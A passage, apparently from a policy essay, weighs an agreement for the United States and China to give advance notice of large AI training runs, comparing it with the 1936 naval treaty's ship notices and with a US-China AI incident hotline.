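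The bargain is attractive only if both governments expect the competition to continue and doubt that a short lead would last. A leader that expected a permanent advantage would lose by warning its rival. Monitoring would also expose secrets, as it would under a ceiling. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, a warning helps only if somebody acts on it.

The 1936 naval treaty provided for advance notice of new ships for a similar purpose, but Japan refused to give any, which made the others suspect the worst. The United States and China have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026. The two sides can use a hotline to report an accident only after it happens, whereas Daley's agreement would require each side to announce a large training run before it begins.
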